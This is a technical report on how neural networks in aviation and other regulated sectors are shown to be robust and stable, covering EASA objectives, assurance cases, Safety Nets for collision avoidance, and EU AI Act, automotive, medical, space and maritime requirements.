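Objective LM-16 asks the applicant to confirm that verification of the trained model is complete. EASA calls this step "verification of verification" and expects the applicant to check that:

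- the test procedures are correct
- the results are correct, with a justification for any discrepancies
- the verification methods cover every requirement for the part that contains the network
- the performance evaluation covers all pairs of ODD parameters
- the stability verification covers the whole ODD.

Testing is meant to give confidence that the network has no unintended behaviour. Measuring which neurons the tests exercise does not help with this. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of them to some degree and that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

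EASA does not specify how densely tests must sample the ODD to "cover" it. An applicant can make a coverage claim easier to judge by stating, for each pair of conditions, the highest flip rate that the tests could have missed. If no flips occur, that rate is about 1% with 300 images and 9.5% with 30.

LM-16 concerns coverage of the documented ODD, and a separate objective, DM-08, requires the applicant to reassess whether that ODD is appropriate. The matching list for the inference model, under IMP-12, omits stability coverage, but IMP-09 requires stability throughout the ODD, so a reviewer should ask for that coverage.

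### Assurance cases

The table only lists results. An assurance case explains why those results should make the product acceptable, and one that deals with safety is called a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

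AMLAS, a method from the University of York, has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. In each stage, developers fill in a ready-made argument pattern with their own claims and evidence. The patterns use goal structuring notation (GSN), a type of diagram that connects claims ("goals") to evidence ("solutions"). A "strategy" explains how the developers have divided a claim into smaller ones, and separate symbols mark context and assumptions. Part of the argument for the sign reader could look like this:

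- **Goal:** The network meets its safety requirements under the specified perturbations.
  - **Context:** The current ODD and perturbation specification
  - **Assumption:** The safety requirements given to the network are correct.
  - **Strategy:** Argue separately about development and deployment.
    - **Goal:** The trained network's flip rate is below 4.5 in 10,000.
      - **Solution:** Test report for 20,000 encounters
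    - **Goal:** The converted network meets the same limit.
      - **Solution:** Test report from the target hardware

The top-level AMLAS pattern has the same division into development and deployment, and the same assumption. Hawkins and colleagues leave the safety case for the whole system to justify that assumption. In the taxiway example, the argument would fail at this assumption if errors came in runs, because the limit of 4.5 in 10,000 would be wrong even though both test reports were sound.

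Translating a system requirement into one for the network also needs justification. In an AMLAS example, a car must identify and correctly locate pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. The corresponding requirement for the network is that each box it draws be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole pedestrian. A reviewer should ask why 10% is safe and 15% would not be.

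An orderly diagram can make a weak argument look stronger than it is. One way to test each step is to assume the evidence is true and ask whether the claim could still be false. For example, a network could have a flip rate of 3.9 in 10,000 and still consistently misread one sign.

Paul and colleagues base their argument on the Overarching Properties, another way to organise assurance. Developers must show that they have defined the right behaviour, that the product behaves as defined, and that anything else in it has no unacceptable effect on safety. The last condition is difficult to show for a neural network because nobody can separate the weights that serve a requirement from those that don't.

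### Combining tests, proofs and probability estimates

No single method covers everything that an applicant needs to show:

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on recorded or randomly disturbed inputs | How often errors occur in the sampled conditions | Very rare failures and worst-case inputs |
| Attacks | That a failure exists | Failures that the search missed |
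| Proofs | That the analysed network has no failure within a region | Everything outside the region |
| Probability estimates | Very small failure rates under an assumed distribution | Other distributions, and failures that the samples never reached |

Applicants can use one method to fill gaps left by another. Suppose a verifier analyses brightness changes for 2,000 randomly chosen sign images. It proves that the reading stays the same for 1,940 of them, refutes this for 4 and leaves 56 undecided. The proved images add nothing to the average flip rate. The tester then tries 3,000 random brightness changes on each undecided image and sees no flips, so at 95% confidence the 56 images together add at most 5 in 10 million to the average flip rate. If the reading flips in 1 out of 20 trials on each refuted image, those four add 1 in 10,000. Nearly all the known risk therefore comes from four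 images, which developers can examine individually.

For a worst-case claim, the 56 undecided images still count as possible failures, and the upper bound on the share of images with a harmful brightness setting is 3.7%.

Agreement between methods is less reassuring if they share an assumption. If an engineer measured the camera noise at the wrong gain setting, the error would affect the tests, proofs and probability estimates. Some of the evidence should therefore come from the real camera. EASA's requirements for the integrated network help because one of the two test environments must include representative interfaces to the sensors.

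### When results disagree

If a test finds a reproducible error inside a region that a verifier has certified, the proof is either wrong or about a different network. The usual causes are an outdated version, a difference in image preparation, rounding, and a fault in the verifier. The applicant should set aside all proofs from the same set-up until it finds the cause, because they may have the same flaw.

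A counterexample from a verifier doesn't necessarily contradict a failure probability close to zero, because the failing region may be tiny. The tester can sample around the counterexample to see how far the region extends. If the region is larger than the estimate allows, the original sampling missed it. If it is tiny, both results are valid, and the tester can use the probability to assess sensor noise and the counterexample to assess attacks.

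Two probability estimates can also conflict. Suppose multilevel splitting gives a failure probability of one in a billion, but 10 million ordinary trials produce two failures. If the splitting estimate were correct, only about one in 20,000 sets of 10 million trials would produce two or more failures. The ordinary trials make fewer assumptions, so the applicant should trust them and look for the fault in the splitting.

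The applicant should not average the results or submit only the better one in any of these cases. LM-16 requires discrepancies to be justified, which is possible only if the records contain both results.

### Safety Nets

For a network with few inputs and a complete table of correct answers, an applicant can test every entry in the table. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used this in a design called a Safety Net, which pairs a network with a list of corrections:

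1. Train the network on the entire reference table.
2. Run it on every entry and store the correct answer wherever it is wrong.
3. In operation, round the measured state to the nearest entry. Use the stored correction if there is one, and otherwise the network's answer.

They tested the design on HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source versions of the ACAS X collision-avoidance systems. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents.

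| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The networks give the wrong answer for about 7,500 entries in HCAS and 814,000 in VCAS, and the corrections fix all of them. A system that used only tables would need at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer has about 512 MB. A more compact storage format could reduce VCAS to an estimated 20 MiB.

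The network's design affects the size of the system but not the correctness of its answers, because a worse network only needs more corrections. Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons produced the smallest systems. Training took 77 hours for HCAS and 269 hours for VCAS. Computing an answer took less than 50 microseconds on a workstation processor, and the collision-avoidance system needs only one answer per second.

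Average agreement can hide differences between networks. In the design experiments, VCAS networks typically had error rates one to two orders of magnitude lower than HCAS networks, yet the final average agreement for VCAS is worse. One or two poor networks among the nine could explain this, so an applicant should report each network separately.

### The earlier hybrid design

Christensen and colleagues built on a 2021 design by Damour and colleagues for the horizontal part of ACAS Xu. Damour's team fixed the speeds of both aircraft and divided a reduced range of inputs into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. For each box, a verifier checked whether all the advice the network could give was consistent with the reference table. The team first used DeepPoly, a fast tool based on abstract interpretation, and then used the slower solvers Reluplex and Planet on the boxes that DeepPoly left undecided.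 The system stored the table's answers for every box that the team could not prove consistent.

The two best designs agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. Their networks took up about 122 and 218 megabytes, but their stored answers took up only 162 and 39 kilobytes. In the DLR's VCAS, by contrast, the corrections take up 99.4% of the space.

The older design covers less of the input range, but its proofs apply to all the values within a box, while the DLR's guarantee applies only to individual table entries. Later work turned the argument for the hybrid into an assurance case in GSN. Its central claim was that the table is the specification, so exact agreement with the table amounts to exhaustive verification.

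### Does a Safety Net supply stability evidence?

Christensen and colleagues list 11 objectives that a Safety Net fulfils or partly addresses: LM-04, LM-09, LM-10, LM-12 to LM-14, LM-16 and IMP-09 to IMP-12. The argument is strongest for LM-04 (generalisation bounds), LM-10 and IMP-11 (verification against requirements). If the table is the specification and the tester has checked every entry, no unseen entries remain to generalise to.

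The claim about stability is weaker. According to the study, testing every entry also provides the evidence for LM-12, so no separate stability tests are needed. But the DLR's test checks each entry on its own and does not compare the advice for slightly different inputs. If the table contains "weak left" at one entry and "weak right" at the next, a Safety Net reproduces the switch exactly.

In HCAS, neighbouring entries are 9° apart in both the other aircraft's bearing and its relative heading. If the angles are evenly spread and sensor noise shifts each by up to 0.5°, about 21% of states are close enough to the midpoint between two entries for the noise to select a different one. How often the advice then changes depends on the table and on the previous advice, which is one of the system's inputs and may reduce flickering.

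A Safety Net also differs from the original system because it rounds to the nearest entry, while the original interpolates between entries. The two can therefore give different advice at states between entries, even though they agree at every entry. Christensen and colleagues describe this deviation as deliberate and leave guarantees for continuous ranges to future work.

However, rounding makes a proper stability analysis fairly easy. All states that round to the same entry receive the same advice, so an applicant can compare neighbouring entries to find every place where a small disturbance can change the advice. HCAS has about 6.3 million neighbouring pairs, not counting diagonal ones. To produce real evidence for LM-12, the applicant could combine the results with measured sensor errors and decide which changes are acceptable. For example, it might accept a switch from "clear of conflict"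 to "weak left" but not one from "strong left" to "strong right".

For LM-13, the study relies on range checks to catch inputs outside the ODD, but these checks would not detect a faulty position report within the permitted range. The claim for IMP-09 also depends on the hardware. If two scores are almost equal, the flight computer may round them differently from the workstation and give a wrong answer for which no correction exists. The applicant should therefore repeat the whole test on the flight computer. At 100 runs per second, the 36.5 million entries in VCAS would take just over four days.

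The team does not claim objective LM-11, although it trained each network five times and kept the best. The spread between those runs would be a useful start for analyzing the stability of the learning algorithm.

Scale is another limitation. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, whereas a table for the full ACAS Xu would have around 1.2 billion entries for each part of the system. The method would not work for a system that reads taxiway signs, because nobody can list every possible image of a sign.

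### Networks that have reached or approached approval

Collins Aerospace chose a simple function for an early application to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its neural network suggests efficient cruising altitudes, and the pilot decides whether to follow them. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the function has assurance level D, which applies when a failure would have minor effects. Collins described the network, its ODD, the training data and process, and test results on accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper that records how such evidence can satisfy the airworthiness requirements. The issue paper settles the means of compliance, but approval of a finished product is a separate step.

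Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC, went further in December 2025 by issuing a special condition on AI in aircraft when it approved a runway-overrun alert for an Embraer aircraft. The system warns pilots if they may be unable to stop on the remaining runway and uses small neural networks with fixed weights. ANAC classes it as AI Level 1 because it only gives warnings. This level describes how the pilot and system divide the work, and the announcement does not give the separate assurance level. Le Journal de l'Aviation reported European certification of Embraer's overrun alert for the E-Jet E2 family in *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (July 2026).

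PilotEye, a camera system from Daedalean and the US manufacturer Avidyne, detects objects such as other aircraft. Avionics News (2023) reported that Daedalean considered level C appropriate. Warwick wrote in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that the company expected certification by early 2025 at the latest. A proposed level and an expected date are much weaker precedents than an approval.

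So far, authorities have approved neural networks only for modest advisory functions. These approvals show that authorities can accept networks with fixed weights, but the published accounts contain no flip rates, perturbation ranges or acceptable levels that another applicant could reuse.

### The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983

A shared standard would reduce the need to negotiate the evidence for each project. EUROCAE and SAE are jointly writing one, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE aimed to publish it by the end of 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) later gave June 2026 as the target. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027, so the first applicants may have to apply the standard without them.

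The first release will cover only assurance levels C and D, because the working group has not agreed on guidance for A and B. It draws on AMLAS, among other sources, and covers the network's development from requirements through data and training to the target hardware.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe different concerns at EASA and the FAA. EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for its rulemaking. The FAA objects to the emphasis on the development process and wants more evaluation of the finished network. It has named six characteristics that applicants should measure: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity and data completeness.

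Sensitivity, the change in output when an input is disturbed, corresponds closely to EASA's trained-model stability, but none of the six characteristics corresponds to learning-algorithm stability. An applicant seeking approval from both authorities could therefore reuse much of the same test data, but might need the retraining study only for EASA.

### Signs of weak evidence

A reviewer with limited time can start by looking for these problems:

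- **The acceptable level is newer than the first test result.** Ask for the dated plan and every earlier version of the limit.
- **The perturbation sizes are round numbers with no measurements behind them.** Ask how the applicant derived them from the ODD.
- **A rate has no confidence bound, or the sample counts video frames as independent.** Ask for the number of separate encounters.
- **Undecided or timed-out cases are missing from the total.** Recalculate the result with those cases as failures.
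- **The only attack is a quick one, or accuracy stays high under enormous perturbations.** Ask for a test by someone outside the development team.
- **Results come from different versions of the network.** Match the version number in each report to the network that will fly.
- **An average is the only result.** Ask for the worst region, the worst images and the worst retrained network.
- **The applicant offers neuron coverage as evidence of thorough testing.** Ask which parts of the ODD the tests missed.
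- **No result ever changed the design or the safety assessment.** Ask for the failed tests and what the engineers did about them.

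## How the requirements differ outside aviation

Neural networks in cars, medical scanners, spacecraft and ships can also give different answers when their input changes slightly. Regulators and standards bodies in these fields also want evidence about robustness, but they differ in how precisely they describe the evidence and in who has to accept it. None sets a binding numerical limit on robustness.

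### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust. These include stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment and policing, and safety components of certain products. Article 15, which Spain's AI supervisory agency reproduces in its robustness guideline (AESIA, 2025), requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's life.

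The article sets no limits and specifies no robustness metrics. The provider (the company that places the system on the market) must state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the provider to state the level of robustness it has tested, but the two articles expressly require metrics only for accuracy.

Article 15 also divides the subject differently from EASA. Its robustness paragraph covers faults and inconsistencies both inside the system and in its surroundings, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as possible solutions. It treats adversarial examples, which EASA puts under robustness, as a cybersecurity matter, along with manipulated training data. Article 15 has no counterpart to learning-algorithm stability. A provider must keep performance consistent over time, but doesn't have to test how much the network would differ if trained with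 another random seed.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary standards first.

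For aircraft, road vehicles and marine equipment, the Act applies indirectly, through each sector's own law. EASA's proposed rules on AI trustworthiness would do this for aviation. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must now write the Act's high-risk requirements into the machinery rules.

### The missing robustness standard

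Harmonised standards should eventually explain what "appropriate" means. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write them, and the Commission then checks whether they reflect the law. If the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it have a "presumption of conformity", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which means authorities assume they meet the requirements the standard covers.

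As of December 2026, there is no such standard for robustness. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) identified only one international robustness standard that the EU had adopted, the overview document ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, and called it "highly generic". It also argued that the choice of tests, metrics and thresholds must depend on the operating conditions, so even a finished standard may let the provider set the numbers.

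The planned standard has also changed its number. AESIA's guideline, revised in December 2025, refers readers to prEN 18229-2 for accuracy and robustness, but Part 2 now covers transparency. The German standards institute still lists Part 2 under the old title. Accuracy is now Part 4, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and robustness is Part 5.

According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German project for Part 5 began on 4 August 2026. The published draft of Part 2 is dated January 2027, about 16 months after the German project for that part began. At the same pace, a draft of Part 5 would appear in December 2027, the month the first duties begin to apply.

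CEN and CENELEC (2025) have introduced a temporary shortcut for such work. If national members support a draft at the enquiry stage, the organisations can skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. The first version may therefore contain errors that reviewers have already pointed out. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the process has also come under scrutiny.

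Work on cybersecurity is further along. The draft standard, prEN 18282, entered its enquiry in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards. Providers may therefore have a standard for attacks before one for sensor noise.

### Spain's robustness guideline

Providers can use AESIA's guideline in the meantime, though it is not binding. It describes the same four properties as ISO (stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability) and adds reliability. The provider chooses the metrics and documents their minimum acceptable values. If the system can't guarantee these values in operation, it must have a way to alert a human operator or shut down.

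One of AESIA's examples is a system that helps the police detect false reports of crimes. The tester takes equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly changes 5% of the words in each and checks how the system's answers change. The example sets no limit on how many answers may change. The test also needs a check that the new words preserve the meaning, because changing one word can turn "he had a knife" into "he had a phone". AESIA considers it especially serious to classify a true report as false, so a provider should set a separate, stricter limit on true reports whose classification changes to false.

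The guideline is less strict than EASA and the ISO draft about when to set the levels. It lets developers choose some thresholds during development, and change the metrics or redesign the experiments if robustness is insufficient. This is reasonable while developers are still improving a system, but a careful provider would then settle the thresholds, metrics and experiments before a final test on fresh data.

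**Certifying robustness.** Section 5.1 says a provider can have a model's robustness certified before and after it enters service. It suggests the Hippocratic License, the RAIL licences and a seal from the Ethicas foundation. The two kinds of licence restrict how people may use software, so carrying one does not show that a network is robust. The section's technical examples are mostly training methods, such as training an image classifier to tolerate compression and cropping. These may make a network more robust, but the provider still has to measure the result. The section therefore offers no equivalent of a certified radius or an authority's approval.

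**Metrics and tests.** Annex I lists many familiar performance scores, including the F1 score, the area under the ROC curve and the root mean squared error. They measure robustness only if the tester calculates them on disturbed inputs. Cohen's kappa, also on the list, is a promising exception. It measures how far two sets of answers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

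Kappa measures stability when it compares a network's answers before and after a disturbance. With 20 equally common signs and a flip rate of 1%, kappa is about 0.99. If 95% of reports to the police are true, the same flip rate gives a kappa of only about 0.89, because kappa discounts chance agreement, which would be 90.5% for such reports. The same minimum kappa would therefore be much stricter for the police system.

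The annex is closer to aviation practice in its list of test methods. It covers statistical tests, expert trials and formal methods, and distinguishes verifiers that account for computer rounding from those that don't. It also describes "maximum stable space", the size of the region in which a network's classification stays the same. AESIA recommends testing on hardware that exactly matches the final system's computing capacity, which is consistent with EASA's separate objectives for the inference model.

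### Road vehicles

The car industry had two general safety standards before it had one for AI. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a memory fault that corrupts a network's weights. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function isn't good enough for the situation. If a camera network misses a pedestrian in low sun, the problem falls mainly under ISO 21448.

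ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers derive requirements for the AI component and its data from the vehicle's safety requirements, and build an assurance argument that the evidence is sufficient. The limits therefore depend on the component's function. For example, a network that triggers emergency braking needs separate limits for missed pedestrians and unnecessary braking, since both can lead to a crash.

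The automotive standard ISO 26262 resembles the safety-assessment route in aviation, but it bases the required level of rigour on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well the driver can prevent the harm. A developer who assumes an attentive driver can therefore justify less demanding work. The developer should test that assumption with drivers who have grown used to the system, as should be done with pilots.

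### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. Its guidance is not binding. The January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that companies report performance with confidence intervals and give separate results for relevant groups, such as patients of different ages or images from different scanners. These groups are comparable to regions of the operational design domain (ODD).

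To cover retraining, a manufacturer can also submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, which describes future changes, the tests for each and the acceptable results. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The acceptable levels are especially important here because a lenient limit would also let weak later versions through without further FDA review.

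In the European Union, some products must meet both the AI Act and their own product law, and the Act as adopted in 2024 included medical devices among them. A manufacturer selling in the EU and another market may therefore need to make two different compliance arguments from the same test results.

### Space

The European Space Agency, national agencies and industry write common standards through the ECSS. Its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) is supporting material, and each project still defines its own requirements. The handbook explains that the existing software requirements suit deterministic control algorithms, so they are not enough to verify machine learning for critical uses.

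The handbook uses many of EASA's concepts, including the ODD and the classification of AI by level of autonomy, but its vocabulary is different. In the handbook, "local robustness" means equivalent responses to similar inputs, which is close to EASA's trained-model stability. "Global robustness" means performing the intended function when inputs are abnormal or unknown, whereas in AESIA's guideline a global property is a guarantee for all possible inputs. A supplier that has tested a few hundred strange images might therefore truthfully report "global robustness" in the handbook's sense, and a reader used to AESIA's definition would think the supplier had proved the property for every possible input.

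One of the suggested tests disturbs the network itself by flipping bits in its stored weights. This imitates a single-event upset, in which a charged particle in space flips a bit in the computer's memory. The effect depends heavily on the number format. In a 32-bit floating-point number, a single flipped bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In an 8-bit weight between −1 and 1, the largest possible change is about 1. Converting a network to 8 bits may therefore make it less sensitive to radiation, even if slightly more sensitive to camera noise.

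The handbook also suggests using neuron coverage as a rough measure of how thorough the test data are, but aviation reviewers have good reason to doubt that measure. The handbook is more convincing about a related use of coverage tools, some of which generate inputs on which the original and quantised networks disagree. An applicant needs exactly these inputs to check the onboard version. The handbook recommends that developers repeat the evaluation and tests after quantisation or any similar optimisation, and test again on the target hardware.

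Space projects can also use machine learning in more critical functions than EASA initially accepts. The handbook excludes only software in the highest category, A. Software in a function whose failure could be catastrophic normally belongs there, but it moves to category B if the project has a suitable "compensating provision", such as separate category A software or an operating procedure. A project could therefore keep a network within the handbook's scope by surrounding it with a "safety cage" of conventional software. EASA and Daedalean were stricter, concluding in their joint report that an added monitor can't lower the assurance level of a network.

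### Shipping

Classification societies are private organisations that write technical rules for ships and check whether ships follow them. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), also known as NI692, is a guidance note from one of the largest. For each quality it evaluates, including robustness, the provider should report at least one metric, an acceptable score, the reasons for both and the result. An example for a network that detects vessels contains these figures:

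| Test | Acceptable accuracy | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with the fast gradient sign method | At least 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Out-of-distribution inputs | At least 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

These limits are only illustrations, and copying them would be unwise. The example gives no perturbation size, so a provider could pass the first test by making the attack very small. The fast gradient sign method is also a weak, single-step attack. In both rows the mean meets the limit but the lowest score doesn't, yet the results are presented as good. A provider should state in advance whether the limit applies to the mean or to the worst result.

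NI692 also covers limits during operation. The deployer, who operates the system, sets limits for the scores that the system records while it runs. These should be "as stringent as possible", and Bureau Veritas may reject them. NI692 mentions a maximum error rate of 0.3 as one that may be insufficient. If a score falls outside its limit, an automatic safeguard should respond, for example by alerting the operator. One sample log has an error rate of 0.064 over an hour, against a limit of 0.08. To calculate an error rate at sea, the ship would need a source of correct answers, perhaps radar or the crew.

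The guidance does not cover integrating a machine learning system into a larger one, so it leaves out how a missed vessel could lead to a collision and how often that may happen. In aviation, the equivalent step matters most for setting acceptable levels.

### The requirements side by side

| Document | Status | Robustness metrics | Source of the levels | Who examines the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
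| EASA's objectives | Guidance for aircraft approval | Applicant's choice | Applicant | EASA |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, not yet applicable | None named | Provider | Provider itself in most stand-alone cases, otherwise an outside body |
| AESIA guideline | Non-binding advice on the Act | Long list of options | Provider | As under the Act |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Depend on the safety requirement | Developer, from the vehicle's safety requirements | Developer, its customers and independent assessors |
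| FDA guidance | Non-binding advice on device approval | Manufacturer's choice | Manufacturer | FDA |
| ECSS handbook | Supporting material for space projects | Depend on the project | Project requirements | Project's customer |
| Bureau Veritas NI692 | Guidance note | Accuracy under attack and on unfamiliar inputs, as examples | Provider and deployer | Bureau Veritas |

A legal duty does not necessarily lead to an earlier or closer review. For most stand-alone systems, the AI Act lets providers assess themselves before sale, and authorities can investigate later, so the first outside review of the robustness evidence may come after an accident. EASA's guidance is not law, but it can be very hard for applicants to ignore because EASA must accept their evidence before it approves a product.

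Two companies could follow the same good procedure for setting a flip-rate limit, and one company's network could still flip eight times as often as the other's. Examining the networks would reveal this, but auditing the procedure would not. The first European standard written for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers the provider's quality management system. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* records the standard's approval in June 2026. A certificate for such a system would be useful evidence that a company controls its data and records its tests, but it would not show that a particular network is robust.

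Fixed limits would be easier to check than limits that each provider chooses and justifies, and they would prevent a provider from choosing one that is easy to meet. But they would have to specify the disturbance, the data and the consequence of an error, which differ between products. In the vessel detector example, an accuracy of 0.85 could be impressive or trivial because the attack is unspecified. Letting providers justify their own limits suits varied products better, but it works only if reviewers have the time and expertise to challenge the justifications.

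### Using the same evidence for an airport tractor

Suppose the maker of the hypothetical taxiway-sign reader wants to sell it for driverless baggage tractors, with the same signs, camera and network. The tractor would come under the machinery rules. If the reader counts as a high-risk safety component, the AI Act's robustness requirements would also apply through those rules.

| Evidence for the aircraft | Use for the tractor |
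|---|---|
| Measurements of camera noise | Keep, if temperature and camera gain stay within the measured range |
| Flip-rate test on 20,000 encounters | Repeat from the tractor's lower viewpoint, with a wider range of rotation |
| Study of 20 retrained networks | Keep as supporting evidence, although Article 15 does not require it |
| Comparison between the trained and converted networks | Keep if the computer and software are identical, and add images from the tractor |
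| Attack results | Reuse in the cybersecurity evidence |
| Acceptable levels | Derive again |

Rotation shows why the most important test doesn't carry over. The aircraft specification allowed 3° in each direction, including 1.5° for the aircraft's roll. If a tractor can roll by 3° on uneven ground, the range grows to 4.5°, and the old test didn't cover a third of it. If all angles in the new range are equally likely, and every sign could flip at the untested ones, the old results show only that the overall flip rate is below about 33%, whereas the aircraft's limit was 4.5 in 10,000.

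The acceptable levels have to change because a mistake has different consequences. On the aircraft, two pilots can look out of the window when the display is wrong, but a driverless tractor that misreads a sign might turn onto a runway. An answer of "unreadable" is harmless on the aircraft, but a tractor that stops whenever it can't read a sign could block a taxiway.

The manufacturer would also have to declare the reader's accuracy in the instructions for use and protect the training data against manipulation, both manageable additions to an aviation file. A tractor maker moving into aviation would have more to do. If it had prepared only for Article 15, it might have no retraining study and no record of how its perturbation sizes relate to the ODD. It could still do the study, but it would have to set the perturbation sizes and acceptable levels before running new tests.
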